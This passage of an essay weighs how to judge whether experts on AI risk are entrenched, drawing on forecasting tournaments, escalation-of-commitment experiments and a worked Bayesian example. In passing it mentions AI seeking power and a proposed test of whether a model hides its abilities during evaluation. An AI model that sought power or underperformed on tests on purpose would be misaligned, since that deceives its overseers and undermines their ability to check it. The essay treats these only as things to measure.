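Other questions mattered mainly to one group or the other. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI do what people intend, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and signs of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many of AI's abilities mattered little to either group. One very informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would take a change among people they trust as a sign of new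 evidence, though it could also reflect a wish to fit in.

### Why they might fail to agree without being entrenched

People who argued for 80 hours and hardly changed their views may not be entrenched, because they were mostly hearing arguments, and someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't change their view again when it is repeated. All the skeptics had taken part in an earlier, larger tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion there, with rewards for sharing good arguments, had not brought the two sides together either.

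The participants also expected that learning the answer to one of their best questions would close only a twentieth of the gap. If they were right, the gap should have closed even less over two months in which events settled almost nothing. A skeptic can respond correctly to evidence without the gap changing much, as the two people who updated on the Hugging Face attack did.

The best argument on the other side is that the disagreement itself is evidence of misplaced confidence. If a skeptic thought the concerned group were as sensible and well-informed as she was, she should have moved a long way towards their view, and they towards hers. Neither did, so each group presumably trusted its own judgement more on this question, and at least one of them was wrong to. But each may have had reasonable grounds for the mistake, since a superforecaster can point to a record of accurate predictions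 and a safety researcher to years of study. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether the groups stayed apart mainly because of explicit arguments, worldviews that are hard to put into words, or motives unrelated to evidence.

The skeptics and the concerned group did differ in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on their continents. Neither starting point is foolish or amounts to a personal stake in the answer.

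Most of the superforecasters did not work on AI, so they come close to being a disinterested group to compare everyone else with. But the team chose them because they had already given an estimate below 1%, in a tournament where their reputations as forecasters were at stake. Many of them also thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Who predicted the near future better?

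If the two groups also disagreed about the next few years, their forecasts could be checked against events to see which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores forecasts from the earlier tournament, which had 169 participants, on the 38 of its 172 questions that had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individuals in neither group beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that trends would continue.

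On AI the experts did better, though both groups expected much slower progress than there was.

| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

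If you divide the experts' figure by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the four results, you get a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. That is far too high, because all four rows reflect much the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. A fair ratio might be closer to 4 than to 65.

The experts may have expected technology in general to move faster, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate elsewhere. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had predicted $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

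None of this shows which group is right about catastrophe. Across the tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions barely correlated with their estimates of the long-run risks. More questions will come due in 2030, which should give a better idea of whether people who forecast well over five to eight years lean towards either view.

### Making it cheaper to be wrong

Someone who would lose their salary if a test went against them has good reason not to agree to it. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared six ways of making it easier to stop. Participants in their experiment made an investment, learned that it was doing badly, and decided how much more money to put in. Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the six methods in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

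| Method | Did people put less into the failing investment? |
|---|---|
| List the advantages and disadvantages of every option before deciding | No |
| Set minimum targets, and change policy if the investment misses them | Yes |
| Make a bad result less threatening, so that people feel less need to justify themselves | Yes |
| Tell people that their decisions are a reliable sign of their ability | No |
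| Tell people that others will judge how they reach their decision | Yes |
| Tell people that others will judge how well their first investment turns out | No, they put in more |

The last two rows differ because the people in them are judged on different things. Someone whose boss will judge her on whether her first choice succeeds needs it to recover, so she keeps putting money into it. If her boss will judge how carefully she decides, she can stop without looking bad. Similarly, a safety institute whose donors ask only whether its warnings came true has a reason to defend them, while one whose donors read its reasoning can withdraw a warning and still look competent.

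This is the least secure part of the result. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication attempt, by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, which failed. They followed the original closely, then tried again with stronger instructions and more people, and neither kind of accountability made any difference. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, also dispute that judging people on their process is always better, although it helped in some of their tasks. FORRT lists no attempt to replicate the findings about minimum targets and less threatening failures.

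Pala and colleagues also describe a 1997 study by William Boulding and others of managers with failing new products. Giving the managers better information didn't help, because they interpreted it to suit the product. Fixing a stopping rule in advance, or handing the decision to somebody else, worked best. In Pala and colleagues' own experiment, information did seem to help. After bad news about a supermarket's strategy, students who saw a diagram of how the causes affected each other invested about €433,000 on average, compared with €624,000 for those who saw nothing extra. But students who got only a plain list of causes did about as well. Even those who saw nothing extra had cut their investment by €150,000 after the bad news, so they weren't escalating.

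These experiments were about money, and applying their results to beliefs about AI is a guess. They suggest three arrangements that take little effort to try.

An institute or company can set a review date and a minimum target. A safety institute might announce that it will cut its published estimate by a third if, by June 2028, no independent group has caught a model hiding its abilities during a test. An AI company might promise to raise its estimate if a group has caught one by then. Someone outside the organisation should hold the rule, since an organisation that writes its own rule can also delete it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Pala and colleagues warn that a fixed stopping rule can keep people from learning as they go, so the organisation should be able to amend the rule, but only before it knows how the test is going.

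It can also bring in reviewers without a stake, such as specialists in a neighbouring field, whom it pays a fixed fee and never hires again. Dunegan and his co-authors gave this approach only conditional support, and the 2022 replication of Staw's business game, which tested this kind of change in responsibility, had mixed results. Bringing in a new reviewer changes little if that person depends on the old reviewer's goodwill.

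Finally, funders can promise money that people keep if they change their minds. Nora, the invented safety researcher, could have a grant that runs for its full term whatever she concludes, with a year's salary if she decides to leave the field. An engineer like Grace could have a contract that lets her keep her shares if she speaks out. Dunegan and his co-authors found no support for the related idea that lowering the risk of a project's failure reduces escalation, so job security may not be enough by itself. The money should also be the same whichever view the person reaches, because a bonus for changing one's mind would make the new belief as suspect as one that a salary depended on.

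### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that Daniel is entrenched. Daniel had predicted that AI agents would be running large companies by the end of 2025. When that didn't happen, he said that only the timing was off and kept his confidence at 95%. The outsider guesses that 60% of entrenched people in his position would respond this way, compared with 30% of people whose confidence is justified, since someone that sure has little reason to move much. These guesses give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of entrenchment.

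Later Daniel and Victor agree on a test. Daniel writes down that he will drop to 85% if it goes against him. It does, and he tells his donors that he is now at 85%. She guesses that 15% of entrenched people would go through with this, compared with 60% of the others, a ratio of 1/4. Her odds that he is entrenched are now

1 × 2 × 1/4 = 1/2

or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%.

She can easily get this wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose she also finds an interview in which Daniel repeats that only the timing was off, and a critic's article complaining about the interview. Neither tells her anything new about him, but if she gives each a ratio of 2, her odds become 1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1/4 = 2, and the probability that he is entrenched jumps to 67%.

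Some signs overlap only partly. Perhaps Daniel also replaced his failed date with a vaguer one. To find how much evidence this adds, she should ask how common it is among people who have already made the timing defence. If 80% of the entrenched ones do it and 67% of the others, the additional likelihood ratio is only 1.2, and her probability that he is entrenched rises from 33% to about 38%.

The list of what Daniel would lose by changing his mind raises the same problem. She may use it to choose her starting odds, but then she can't count his book and his donors again as signs. If the book and donors had led her to start at 80%, the two original signs would have brought her down to 67%.

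All these ratios are guesses, so she should try others. If the first could be anything from 1.5 to 3 and the second from 1/6 to 1/2, then starting from even odds, her answer could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. That range is too wide for a verdict on Daniel, but she can still use it to decide how much weight to give his warnings.

Suppose, as before, that an expert with justified confidence would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, while an entrenched expert would warn 95% and 90% of the time. If there is a one in three chance that Daniel is entrenched, he would warn 85% of the time if the danger were real and about 43% of the time if it weren't. His warning is therefore about twice as likely if the danger is real, so someone who had put the danger at 10% should move to about 18% on hearing it.
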